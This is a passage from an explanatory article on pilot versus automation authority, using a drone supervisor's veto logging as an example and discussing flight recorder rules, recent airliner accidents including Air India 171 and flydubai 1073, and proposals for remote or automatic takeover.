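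Sudden refusals can also be confusing. The supervisor reports every veto, but vetoes aren't due to appear on the pilot's display until Project Ghost's eighth phase. Until then, a pilot whose turn is capped at 1.8 rad/s feels much the same unresponsive stick that the developer wanted to avoid. A display may not be enough either, since most of the remote operators in the robot experiment missed the signals on their screens. A simulator study could settle the question by having drone pilots try each design and comparing how often they over-correct.

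### When the supervisor is wrong

Project Ghost rejected an "expert mode" that would turn the vetoes off, because the developer is the only person likely to use it and, according to the record, "Self-overrides at 3 a.m. are how incidents happen." It also gives experienced pilots no extra authority. It accepts that its supervisor will at some point wrongly refuse a skilled pilot, who will bear the consequences.

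Two of the other rejected alternatives would in effect have kept the original rule, which gave the pilot full authority within the invariants. According to the record, crashes caused by pilots on real hardware would be worse than a small loss of authority. That may be true, but the record cites no accident data for its choice of rows. A learned model was rejected both because of the missing data and because nobody could audit its decisions.

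Hazard analysis is a more systematic way to choose the rows before there is any accident data. Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, in which the analyst considers each command in context and asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Project Ghost's table mostly covers the first question. The second would raise the case of a pilot who tilts the drone sharply to avoid a person while its perception is not working. The supervisor would refuse that command, and the analyst would have to decide whether the refusal was worth the risk.

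No switch or configuration option removes a row from the table, in simulation or on hardware, though a deployment may add rows. The developer can still change the rules between flights by writing a new design record. So the pilot cannot lift the restriction during a flight, but between flights it depends on how carefully the same person reviews a change.

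## How degrading commands are recorded

The developer who reviews Project Ghost's override rules between flights needs to know how they worked in the air, as does an investigator after a crash. Both have to reconstruct what the pilot commanded, what data the system had at that moment, what it did and what happened next. If the log records only that a drone spun and hit a wall, they can't tell whether the cause was the pilot's command, a bad position estimate or a software fault.

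### An obeyed command and a refused one

Project Ghost logs an event called PILOT_OVERRIDE_DEGRADED when the drone obeys a degrading command. It logs PILOT_VETOED when the supervisor refuses, delays or reduces a command. The two events must contain different information.

| What an investigator needs | PILOT_OVERRIDE_DEGRADED | PILOT_VETOED |
|---|---|---|
| What the pilot asked for | No field | The kind of command, and the numerical pilot inputs at that moment |
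| What the system knew | The perception mode and the validity label | The perception mode |
| What it did | No field, but the event itself means that it complied | The action (cap, defer, reject or replace) and a short reason |
| What happened next | No field | No field |
| Severity | Not specified | Warning, or error if perception is dead |

The following entries are illustrations with invented times and values. They continue the example of the drone whose pilot demands a fast turn in a corridor with plain white walls.

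```
ILLUSTRATION: degrading command obeyed
time                  41.20 s
event                 PILOT_OVERRIDE_DEGRADED
mode                  LOW_TEXTURE
validity              DEGRADED
```

```
ILLUSTRATION: command reduced by the supervisor
time                  42.00 s
event                 PILOT_VETOED
severity              WARN
intent                AGGRESSIVE_MANEUVER
mode                  VIO_LOST (visual-inertial tracking lost)
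action                cap
reason                more dead-reckoning drift
pilot_input_snapshot  yaw rate 2.8 rad/s
```

Project Ghost does not require a time field, but it stores veto events in MCAP, an open file format for robotics data that timestamps every message.

The first entry shows that the pilot gave a degrading command 0.8 seconds before the second entry, while the camera was still tracking a few points, so the command may have caused the loss of tracking. An investigator who read only the second entry would conclude that the pilot turned too fast after the drone had lost tracking. The first entry does not record how fast the pilot wanted to turn, or even that the command was a turn, so the investigator would have to find the stick data elsewhere in the log.

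The veto event also lacks a field for position uncertainty, even though the supervisor refuses some return-to-launch commands because that uncertainty is above 80% of a limit. Adding the field would let an investigator check the decision directly. The obeyed event should include the pilot's inputs, which the software already collects for vetoes.

In Project Ghost's original record on pilot authority, a review starts with the history of perception modes, while in its later record on vetoes, a review starts with a list of veto events. The mode history is the better starting point because it shows when sensing got worse, whether or not the supervisor intervened. In the corridor example, a reviewer who began with the vetoes would see the capped turn first and might never look for the earlier command.

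Project Ghost takes its vetoes from a fixed table, but it gives only one example of a degrading command that it obeys and logs, and does not define the category. If one programmer logs every stick movement in low texture and another logs only fast turns, their totals will not be comparable. The project also does not specify how many log entries a long command produces. If the supervisor checks 50 commands a second and logs each veto separately, a one-second turn produces 50 entries. One entry for the start and another for the end would be easier to read.

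Breaches of the safety invariants have their own event, SAFETY_VIOLATION, with the highest severity, "critical".

### The mode selected and the mode flown

PX4 has a status message that describes the whole vehicle, and an investigator can work out what the pilot did from how it changes. *VehicleStatus (UORB message)* lists separate fields for the mode the user selected and the mode that is active, because the two can differ during a failsafe. Other fields show whether a failsafe is active and whether the user took over during one.

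In the earlier example of the quadcopter that lost its radio signal, the selected mode would stay at Position while the active mode changed to Hold and then to Return. If the colleague at the ground station then chose another mode, the two fields would match again, as they do in ordinary flight. The takeover flag matters because it records that somebody overrode a failsafe.

The message also records the latest reason for disarming. Its codes distinguish a kill switch, a radio switch, a stick gesture, a landing and a failsafe, so an investigator can tell whether the software or a switch stopped the motors, but not whether anyone meant to use the switch. In the ArduPilot crash described earlier, an arm/disarm switch on a joystick was already in the wrong position when control passed to the joystick. A similar code would have identified the switch but not the handover that made its position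 matter.

Several things are missing from this message:

- the positions of the sticks
- the quality of the position estimate
- the controller that selected the mode
- the fault that triggered a failsafe, apart from a few flags such as a lost ground-station link
- any request that PX4 refused

If a pilot grabs the sticks during the hold delay, this message does not record it, because the mode does not change. PX4 publishes stick positions and fault flags in other messages, so an investigator has to combine several of them to see what the pilot tried to do. Project Ghost's veto event records most of that information in one place.

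### What airliners must record

An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements, called parameters, but does not label which commands were degrading. The current US rule for airlines, eCFR's *§ 121.344 Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 parameters. Turbine-powered airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and the last three apply only to the Boeing 737. Some aircraft built before late 1991 need to record only 18. The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must normally keep the latest 25 hours of data.

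The sampling rates are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121—Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012). In that edition, aircraft built since 6 December 2010 have these intervals:

| Parameter | Time between samples |
|---|---|
| Pilot's pitch, roll and rudder inputs | 0.125 s |
| Positions of the main control surfaces | 0.125 s |
| Angle of attack | 0.5 s |
| Autopilot on or off | 1 s |
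| Autopilot and autothrottle modes | 1 s |
| Stick shaker (stall warning) | 1 s |
| Failure of a critical flight or engine computer | 4 s |

Eight samples a second are enough to follow most stick movements. For slightly older aircraft, the interval is 0.25 seconds for pitch and roll and 0.5 seconds for the rudder, so a pilot could push and release a pedal between two samples and the recorder would show no movement. Older recorders may also sample two controls alternately, which the rule forbids for the newer aircraft.

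The US list has no entry for the control law, although a change of law can remove stall protection. The entries for autopilot modes and computer failures give only indirect evidence of such a change. LegalFix's *Section 25.1459* reproduces a rule that may fill this gap. It requires an evaluation of any novel or unique design feature to decide whether the feature needs its own recorded parameters. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2016) lists 82 numbered parameters and has a similar provision for individual aircraft that first receive a certificate of airworthiness from 2023 onwards. In practice, investigators have determined when the control law changed on Air France 447, Qantas 72 and AirAsia 8501.

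### Why the stick and the surface need separate records

If cables connect the stick to a control surface, moving one usually moves the other, so a recording of either shows roughly what both did. EASA therefore accepts a recording of either the pilot's input or the surface position on aircraft where moving the surface also moves the pilot's controls. On all other aircraft, including typical fly-by-wire designs, the recorder must store both. Where the two pilots can move their controls independently, it must also store each pilot's input.

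The US rules grew out of accidents in which this information was missing. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) followed NTSB recommendations made after two Boeing 737 accidents, one involving United Airlines and the other USAir. Neither aircraft's flight data recorder recorded the rudder or its pedals. The NTSB eventually concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. Investigators could have seen this directly from separate recordings of the pedals and the rudder. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) added further rudder parameters because of the same accidents.

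On a fly-by-wire aircraft, a mismatch between the stick and the control surfaces may mean that a protection was working properly. When the test pilot of the modified F-16 rolled hard towards the geofence, Guardrails kept the aircraft almost level. A recording of a fully deflected stick and nearly still ailerons would look the same if the actuators had jammed. Also recording the computer's command to the actuators would distinguish the two cases. If the command matches the surface but not the stick, the software changed the pilot's input. If it matches the stick but not the surface, the actuator is the more likely cause.

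### Switches that the recorder may miss

Regulators have concentrated on sticks, pedals and trim, but crews often degrade an aircraft with other controls. The Lufthansa crew turned off their stall protection with an air data pushbutton, which the US list does not include separately. Investigators had to infer that someone had pulled the circuit breakers on AirAsia 8501 and that the trim switches were back on in Ethiopian Airlines 302. In all three cases, the command mattered more than most of the stick movements made around the same time.

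Cameras could record pilot behavior that data and voice recorders miss. According to a summary of a recorder standard on GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site, this includes some actions, as well as gestures such as pointing at a faulty gauge. The summary adds that investigators have found recordings of the crew's interaction with the cockpit very useful when available.

EASA's list does cover one switch that matters for overrides, the on/off switch for ground proximity and ground collision avoidance systems. The recorder should store its position and the systems' alerts. Auto GCAS on fighters needs at least as much recording, because pilots can turn it off. If a fighter hits the ground, investigators have to know whether the system was off, had failed, or was on and did not react. A log of when each recovery began, the predicted path and the pilot's stick input would also help settle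 disputes about saves, such as the one over the F-22.

Project Ghost has an advantage in recording degrading commands because its pilot can command the drone almost only through software, which can log every request. One exception is pulling out the battery.

### Air India 171

A recorder can capture a switch's position perfectly and still leave the main question open. Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787-8, crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

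In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about one second apart. According to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), this happened roughly three seconds after liftoff, and the crew moved both switches back within 10 to 14 seconds. The engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover in time.

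The voice recorder picked up one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not. The AAIB paraphrased this exchange, did not identify the speakers and reached no conclusion about who or what had moved the switches. The exchange establishes only that one pilot believed the other had cut off the fuel and that the other denied it. Hindustan Times suggests that the denial points to an unintended cutoff, which is one possible reading.

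The one-second gap may also be inexact. The US sampling rules list the fuel cut-off lever among the additional engine parameters to be recorded once a second where capacity permits. If a recorder samples both switches together at that rate and shows them moving one sample apart, the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. The 787's recorder may sample them faster, which would make the figure more precise.

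Investigators have since looked for mechanical causes. In 2018 the FAA had warned that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches could be disengaged, which would make the switches easier to move by accident. IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) reports that the Indian government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism. The manufacturer was still examining the complete thrust control module in Seattle. A sound lock makes accidental movement less likely but does not establish whether anyone moved the switches or why.

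The investigation was still open at the beginning of December 2026. The government had promised the Supreme Court a draft final report in early October (Mohanty, 2026, *Final Ahmedabad crash probe report to be submitted in October*). On 18 November its lawyer told the court that the investigation was at its "fag end" and asked for another two to three weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*). On 30 November a pilots' federation asked the AAIB to examine an electrical failure that the same aircraft had suffered in 2022. The federation said it was not suggesting the failure had necessarily caused the crash (Business Standard, *Ahmedabad plane crash*). Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that no date had been set for the final report.

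Shortly before the preliminary report came out, the aviation site The Air Current cited unnamed sources who said the investigation had narrowed to the movement of the fuel switches. TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing* repeats that account and its warning that the focus could change. The preliminary report confirmed that the switches had moved. The AAIB has not published a finding that either pilot moved them to cutoff.

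Drone logs have the same limit. The input snapshot in a Project Ghost veto event records the values that reached the software, but not whether a person, a stuck switch or a faulty receiver produced them.

### Clock errors and lost data

Investigators need accurate clocks to establish the order of events and work out what caused what. The US specifications let a flight recorder's clock drift by 0.125% per hour, or 4.5 seconds, and require all the recorded data to be correlated in time to within one second. Investigators can align the data recorder with the voice recorder using the moments when a pilot pressed the radio transmit button, which can leave a mark on both. On Air India 171, the measured time between the switch movement and one pilot's question about it depends on this kind of alignment.

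An error of one second matters more on a small drone. In the corridor example, the pilot's fast turn began 0.8 seconds before the supervisor capped it. If the investigator took the stick inputs from the radio controller's log, which stamped them one second late, the turn would appear to start after the drone had lost tracking. The pilot would then seem to have reacted badly to a loss of tracking that the turn may have caused.

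PX4 timestamps its status message in microseconds since the system started. These timestamps are precise within one flight but don't give the date or time of day. To align the log with a ground station's log or a bystander's video, an investigator needs an event that appears in both, such as the motors starting.

Crashes also destroy data. An airliner's recorder sits in a crash-resistant container with an underwater locating device, but it can still lose power. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2005) proposed a more reliable power supply, separate recorders and faster sampling. EASA expects recorders to monitor themselves for lost power, failed equipment and data that was not stored. The recorder does not have to report these faults to the crew automatically, so an aircraft can fly with a recorder that has stopped working.

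A cheap drone usually has only a memory card for recording data. Its software often collects data in working memory and writes it to the card in blocks, so if the battery comes loose on impact, the last block is lost. That block covers the seconds just before the crash, when a veto or an override matters most. Because vetoes and overrides are rare, the software could write each one to the card immediately and also send a copy to the ground station, although it can't send the copy when the drone is out of radio range.

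### Reading the log after a bad outcome

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, affects how people judge a degrading command. A log would contain almost the same entry for switching the electric trim back on during the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight and during Ethiopian Airlines 302. The Lion Air captain did so briefly and landed safely, so the attempt looks like sensible troubleshooting, while the same action looks like a fatal mistake on the Ethiopian flight because it crashed.

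The name PILOT_OVERRIDE_DEGRADED adds to this problem because it labels the pilot's command as harmful before anyone knows the result. The pilot may have been dodging a cable that the camera missed. A neutral name, with the reason left blank until someone has asked the pilot, would make it easier to consider that possibility.

Reviewers can reduce the bias by considering only what the pilot could have known at each moment. This requires a record of the displays as well as the sensors, since pilots act on what their instruments show. EASA's list for newer aircraft includes the speed and altitude on each pilot's main display, along with the flight director's commands. A record of those commands would have been useful in investigating Air France 447. Aircraft types certified before 2023 need to record them only if doing so requires no extensive modification. Project Ghost does not yet show vetoes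 on the pilot's display, so a veto event proves that the supervisor refused a command but not that the pilot knew about the refusal.

Logs from flights that ended well are just as important to review. Project Ghost describes its reviews as a response to incidents, but obeyed degrading commands are logged on every flight. If a developer reviewed 100 of these commands and found that the pilot had been right in 30, 0.3 would be a first estimate of *p*, the probability in the earlier formula for deciding whether to obey. Airlines already analyse data from ordinary flights in flight data monitoring programmes.

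Refused commands are harder to assess, because nobody sees what would have happened if the drone had obeyed. Project Ghost's recorded flights are meant to replay identically, so the developer could rerun one in the simulator with the veto removed. The replay would become less reliable after about a second, because a real pilot would have reacted to the drone's changed behavior.

### Blame and learning

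The international rules for accident investigation, known as Annex 13, are meant to help investigators learn from accidents and recommend improvements. Much of what they learn never reaches other operators. Final reports are generally due within a year, but about half of international investigations lack one, according to *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* reports that the usual explanation is a shortage of qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone crashed the aircraft deliberately.

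Families and courts may want the same data to establish fault. The father of Air India 171's captain has asked a court for an independent inquiry because he believes the authorities suspect his son of shutting down the engines, according to flightlevel.be's *Onderzoek naar crash Air India nadert eindfase*.

Regulators limit some uses of recordings for this reason. EASA tells airlines to get the crew's consent before using cockpit voice recordings for safety work, and to keep any retraining constructive and non-punitive. Airlines may go further in cases of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Under a rule reprinted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, the US FAA does not use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. This rule protects voice recordings, which a drone's event log does not contain.

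A pilot who expects to be punished for every logged override may hesitate to switch off a faulty protection, or may do it in a way that leaves no record, such as pulling a circuit breaker. An operator can reduce this risk by deciding before the first flight who may read the log and for what purpose. Project Ghost has little need for such a policy while its developer is also its only likely pilot. But the developer also wrote the vetoes, chose the reasons that appear in the log and will judge whether a refusal was right, so an outside reviewer would be more likely than the developer to notice a bad rule.

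## Whether a pilot should ever lose the last word

The developer of Project Ghost was free to rank the supervisor above the pilot, but in crewed aviation the law appears to rank the pilot higher. Section 91.3 of the US flight rules makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may also break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

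Section 91.3 ranks the pilot in command above the rest of the crew, the passengers and the airline's managers, but it does not require the aircraft to carry out every command. Regulators certified Airbus's hard limits while rules like this were in force.

The rule also gives the last word to a particular person, normally the captain on an airliner. The captain keeps that authority even while the co-pilot is flying or the captain is out of the cockpit, but the controls respond to whoever is holding them.

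### Authority that the pilot cannot take back

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a conference that a human can delegate authority to automation and later revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Aerospace America (2026) reports that she also applied this to remote pilots.

An autopilot fits her description because the pilot can disconnect it at any time, but a hard limit does not, because the pilot never chose to delegate that authority and cannot take it back. If an Airbus hits a hillside while its pilot holds the stick fully back, the pilot in command is still responsible for the flight, even though the manufacturer decided how hard the aircraft could pull up.

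There are two ways to give the same party both authority and responsibility again. The manufacturer could accept responsibility for what happens when its software blocks a command, which would give it a strong reason to justify every limit. Or the pilot could have a way to remove the limit, such as the emergency button that Rogers recommended for Airbus aircraft.

Pritchett's main complaint is that automation does most of the flying while people watch for rare failures, a job they do badly, and that most automation cannot detect its own limits and signal that it needs help. She also objects to using "pilot error" as an argument for more automation. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, she said, and crews usually deal with them without anyone else noticing. This is a good reason to keep a capable pilot on board, but a weaker reason to let that pilot exceed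 every limit, since few of those malfunctions can have required it.

### What the pilots' associations want

*Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, published by the European Cockpit Association in August 2025, calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. The association, which represents European pilots, wants automation to assist human decisions without replacing them. It expects pilots to step in when automated systems fail or behave unpredictably, and cites the 737 MAX accidents as an example of automation that sidelined pilots' judgement.

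IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, sets a more exact standard. It says pilots must stay aware of every automated system that affects the aircraft's path, speed or energy, be able to override or disengage it instantly, and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. Read literally, this standard rules out any hard limit that pilots can't quickly switch off.

Both organisations represent people whose jobs depend on the answer, but the accident record gives them some support. The Lufthansa crew whose sensors froze needed to disable a protection, and so did the crew who flew the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed. The European paper treats the pilot as the safeguard throughout and does not discuss pilots who lose consciousness or want to crash.

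### When the pilot cannot fly

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a light or small business aircraft when its pilot cannot continue flying. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated, such as a long lack of response or a dangerous loss of cabin pressure. It then chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, lands and stops the engines. A pilot can retake control by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. According to Mint, more than 2,000 aircraft now have the system.

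Autoland's first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. The cabin lost pressure, and the two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically and broadcast a recorded radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious.

The pilots left the system on. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explained that they were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could use either all of the system or none of it. They watched it fly, ready to take over if it malfunctioned, and it landed safely. The operator said the pilots were using their authority under section 91.3. Their choice also matches Pritchett's description of delegation, because they could have revoked the delegation at any moment.

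The cancel button made the system's mistake about the pilots harmless. It also serves as a rough test of whether the pilot is fit to fly, since an unconscious person cannot press it. The test is imperfect because a pilot short of oxygen may feel well and cancel a landing they need.

Fighter pilots were wary of Auto GCAS at first, but came to trust it partly because they could turn it off. An off switch only slightly reduces the protection for a pilot who loses consciousness, but a pilot who intends to crash can use it to disable the system.

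### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The co-pilot had control because the cockpit door was locked. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could keep locked against hijackers. Crew outside can request entry with a code, but a pilot inside can refuse it. The captain, though outside the cockpit, was still the pilot in command, so the lock let the co-pilot override the person with final legal authority.

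The same lock is less of an obstacle when the pilot inside is unconscious. In 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted over Spain while the captain was in the toilet, and nobody was at the controls for ten minutes. The captain got back into the cockpit by entering an emergency code. enikos.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο εκ νέου οι όροι για την ασφάλεια του πιλοτηρίου* points out that a conscious attacker could have blocked the request to enter.

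Deliberate crashes are rare, but each can kill everyone on board. Arvinte (2026), in *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul*, cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 800 deaths since 2005 in crashes that US officials suspected or confirmed pilots caused deliberately. Much of that total is disputed. The Germanwings crash and a 2013 crash that investigators blamed on a Mozambican pilot account for 183 deaths. Most of the rest come from crashes such as Malaysia Airlines 370, China Eastern's in 2022 and Air India 171, which local investigators have not found to be deliberate.

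### Flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, a flydubai Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 people on board dived from its cruising altitude a little over two hours after take-off. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates said their preliminary findings pointed to an attempted terrorist act in which the co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe and tried to seize control.

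According to Israeli officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *Flydubai cockpit attack*, the injured captain released the cockpit door, and passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot. Two other flydubai pilots travelling on the flight then took the controls and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia, although the dive had torn off most of the rudder.

A passenger with no flying experience says that, before those pilots arrived, he found nobody at the controls and pulled back on the control column. The tracking data do not show who ended the dive. According to Tiền Phong's *Vụ cơ trưởng bị tấn công*, Steve Ganyard, a retired US colonel, told ABC News that the aircraft had probably exceeded its design speed and that a pull of about 4 g could have broken it.

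News reports put the drop at 14,000 to 20,000 feet, largely because they cover different parts of the flight. Aaj Tak's *खौफ के वो 30 सेकेंड* gives the most detailed altitudes, from the tracking service Flightradar24.

| Reported drop | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 14,125 ft in 29 seconds | The steepest recorded part, from 30,875 to 16,750 ft |
| More than 17,000 ft in under two minutes | From cruising altitude at 34,000 ft to the bottom of the first dive, at about 16,600 ft |
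| 20,000 ft | From cruising altitude to about 14,000 ft, after a climb and a second descent |
| 14,300 ft in 37 seconds | Apparently the first dive, from less detailed early data |
| 16,000 ft in 30 seconds | No part of the recorded flight |

The last figure comes from a Reuters article, *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026), which also reports that airline executives consider a rogue pilot hard to guard against. For the figure to be right, the aircraft would have had to lose another 1,875 feet in one extra second, nearly four times its average rate of descent.

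The fall is therefore best summarized as about 14,100 feet in 29 seconds, out of about 17,400 feet lost in the first dive. The data has an 18-second gap just before the steepest part of the dive. The average rate over those 29 seconds was about 29,000 feet per minute, whereas airliners normally descend at 1,500 to 3,000, according to NDTV's *flydubai Flight Dropped 14,300 Feet In 37 Seconds, Nearly Went Supersonic*.

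### Which dangerous acts a limit could stop

The 737 has no hard limit on how far a pilot can push the nose down. The aircraft's ground speed rose from 387 to 598 knots during the dive, which implies an average path roughly 30 degrees below the horizontal. Airbus's normal law stops the nose at 15 degrees down and raises it if the aircraft goes too fast, so an Airbus pilot pushing the stick fully forward would get a gentler dive.

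The limit would mainly delay the crash. An aircraft descending at 15 degrees and 500 knots loses about 13,000 feet per minute and falls from 34,000 feet to sea level in just over two and a half minutes. The overspeed protection would lengthen the descent further. Extra minutes are useful only if somebody can reach the controls, as the people on flydubai 1073 did. The Germanwings captain had about ten minutes but could not get through the door.

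Envelope limits also don't stop dangerous commands that look ordinary. Germanwings 9525 descended on autopilot at about 3,300 feet per minute, well inside its flight envelope. The table compares envelope limits with an automatic terrain recovery like Auto GCAS's.

| Deliberate act | Envelope limits | Automatic terrain recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Steep dive | Make it gentler | Could stop it near the ground |
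| Steady descent into a mountain | No effect | Could stop it, if the pilot cannot switch it off |
| Crash at an airport after a normal approach | Little effect | Little effect, because it has to allow landings |
| Shutting down the engines | No effect | Cannot keep an aircraft up without thrust |

An attack on an airport is a realistic case. UAE prosecutors allege that the flydubai co-pilot had planned a suicide attack on Ben Gurion Airport (Pavithran, 2026, *flydubai incident probe*). That was the flight's destination, so an aircraft making such an attack could have followed its planned route until the last minute or so.

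WTOP News' *How safe are cockpits?* (2023) reports that in October 2023 an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air jet tried to cut the fuel to its engines, and the crew subdued him. Software could refuse to shut down both engines in flight, but a simple block could prevent a restart, because Boeing's procedure for restarting two failed engines includes moving both fuel switches to cutoff and back. Pilots also need to cut the fuel to an engine that is on fire.

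An autopilot with a terrain map might have interrupted the Germanwings descent with a simple check that rejected target altitudes below the ground ahead. The co-pilot could still have disconnected it and flown down by hand, so only a terrain recovery system that he could not disable could have stopped him completely. But a crew would then have no defence if that system acted on a false reading, which was Rogers's objection to automatic terrain recovery without an override.

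Requiring two pilots to agree before switching off the recovery would address part of this problem, since a lone attacker could not switch it off. But the rule would also prevent a pilot whose colleague had fainted from doing so, even if the system was pushing the aircraft the wrong way.

Boeing appears to be looking for a compromise. People familiar with its plans told the Wall Street Journal that its next new aircraft will leave pilots the final say, but will probably have new automatic safeguards that make it harder to crash, by accident or on purpose. Arvinte and ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026) give matching accounts. Boeing declined to discuss deliberate crashes and said it supported legislation on pilots' mental health.

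If pilots keep the final say, such safeguards can delay a determined attacker or require more steps, but they cannot stop one who knows how to override them. The delay or extra steps would still have some value when another person is in the cockpit.

### Taking control away from the cockpit

A more radical idea is to let a computer or someone on the ground take over and lock the pilots out. Weeks after the hijackings of September 2001, President George W. Bush promised to look for technology that would let controllers land a distressed aircraft by remote control. In 2006, Boeing patented an "uninterruptible autopilot". According to Mint, the system would detect a security breach, isolate the pilots and give control to a qualified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Boeing says it has never installed the system on its commercial aircraft.

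Flydubai 1073 shows how little time a remote operator might have. The aircraft began to lose height at 05:21 GMT and had reached the bottom of its first dive by 05:22:40, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Bốn giờ kinh hoàng trên chuyến bay FlyDubai 1073*. It sent the general emergency code at 05:28 and the code for unlawful interference at 05:35. A ground operator who waited for either code would have been too late for both dives, and only software on the aircraft could have reacted quickly enough.

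Such software would need a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose one flight in 100 million has a pilot who will try to crash it, and the software wrongly takes over one flight in a million. It would then make 100 false takeovers for every real one. Even if every real takeover saved the aircraft, the software would save more aircraft than it destroyed only if more than 99 in 100 false takeovers ended safely. These rates are invented, but the problem remains for any event this rare.

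The flydubai dive would be easy to detect because no ordinary manoeuvre loses height that fast. The Germanwings descent would be much harder to tell from a normal one until the aircraft got close to the mountains. A threshold low enough to catch it early would also flag normal descents.

A false takeover would be worse than a false Autoland activation because the crew could not cancel it. To resist an attacker, the system must also be impossible to turn off with the cockpit's switches and circuit breakers, which crews have used to stop faulty automation. The two 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS killed almost twice as many people as the Germanwings and Mozambican crashes together.

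An autopilot that locks out an attacker might also lock out rescuers. The off-duty pilots on flydubai 1073 could save the aircraft because its controls responded to whoever held them. A locked autopilot would have had to either land a badly damaged aircraft without most of its rudder or detect that trustworthy pilots had replaced the attacker.

Any remote link could also be hacked, and fear of this helped keep such systems out of passenger aircraft. Encryption makes an attack harder, but the link still creates a way to fly the aircraft from outside. A stolen key or a flaw in shared software could expose a whole fleet, whereas a rogue pilot threatens one aircraft at a time. Removing the link closes that route, though attackers could still try to corrupt the software during maintenance or an update.

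Someone would also have to hold the key that authorises a takeover. Flydubai 1073 was an Emirati airline's flight to Israel that dived over Saudi Arabia, and Israel scrambled fighters because it feared a hijacking. Each of the three governments could claim the right to order a takeover, and might not trust another with it. Giving the key to the airline or to Boeing would avoid some of that dispute, but their employees can turn rogue too. Splitting it between two organisations would protect against one rogue employee, but using it would take time that the flydubai crew did not have.

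If the captain lost control of the aircraft to someone else, responsibility would have to pass with it. A remote pilot who took over could become the pilot in command and answer for the flight. If software took over by itself, no pilot would have delegated control, and by Pritchett's reasoning the locked-out captain would still be responsible for a flight they could not influence.

### A second person at the controls

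Philip Baum, an aviation security specialist, suggests the smaller change of letting a timer or someone on the ground override the cockpit door lock (reported in MK.ru's *Нападение на борту самолета вызвало вопросы по поводу безопасности полетов*, 2026). A hacker who got into that system could open the door but not fly the aircraft. A timer needs no access from outside the aircraft, but it has to be short enough for the crew to intervene and long enough to keep hijackers out. Ten minutes would have been too long on Germanwings 9525.

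Another defence is never to leave a pilot alone in the cockpit. Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended keeping two authorised people there at all times. It left the decision to airlines in 2016, then restored the two-person arrangement as its preferred approach in May 2026, without making it binding. The second person is usually a cabin crew member, who could open the door for the captain but may not be able to overpower a pilot or fly the aircraft.

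The same concern counts against plans to let one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. Airbus has worked on such plans, although it says it supports a two-pilot cockpit. Boeing says its next new aircraft will have two pilots. Michael Whitaker, a former head of the FAA, called a malicious pilot alone at the controls "a huge risk" for the concept.

Having two pilots in the cockpit did not prevent the attack on flydubai 1073. It did mean that someone inside could open the door.
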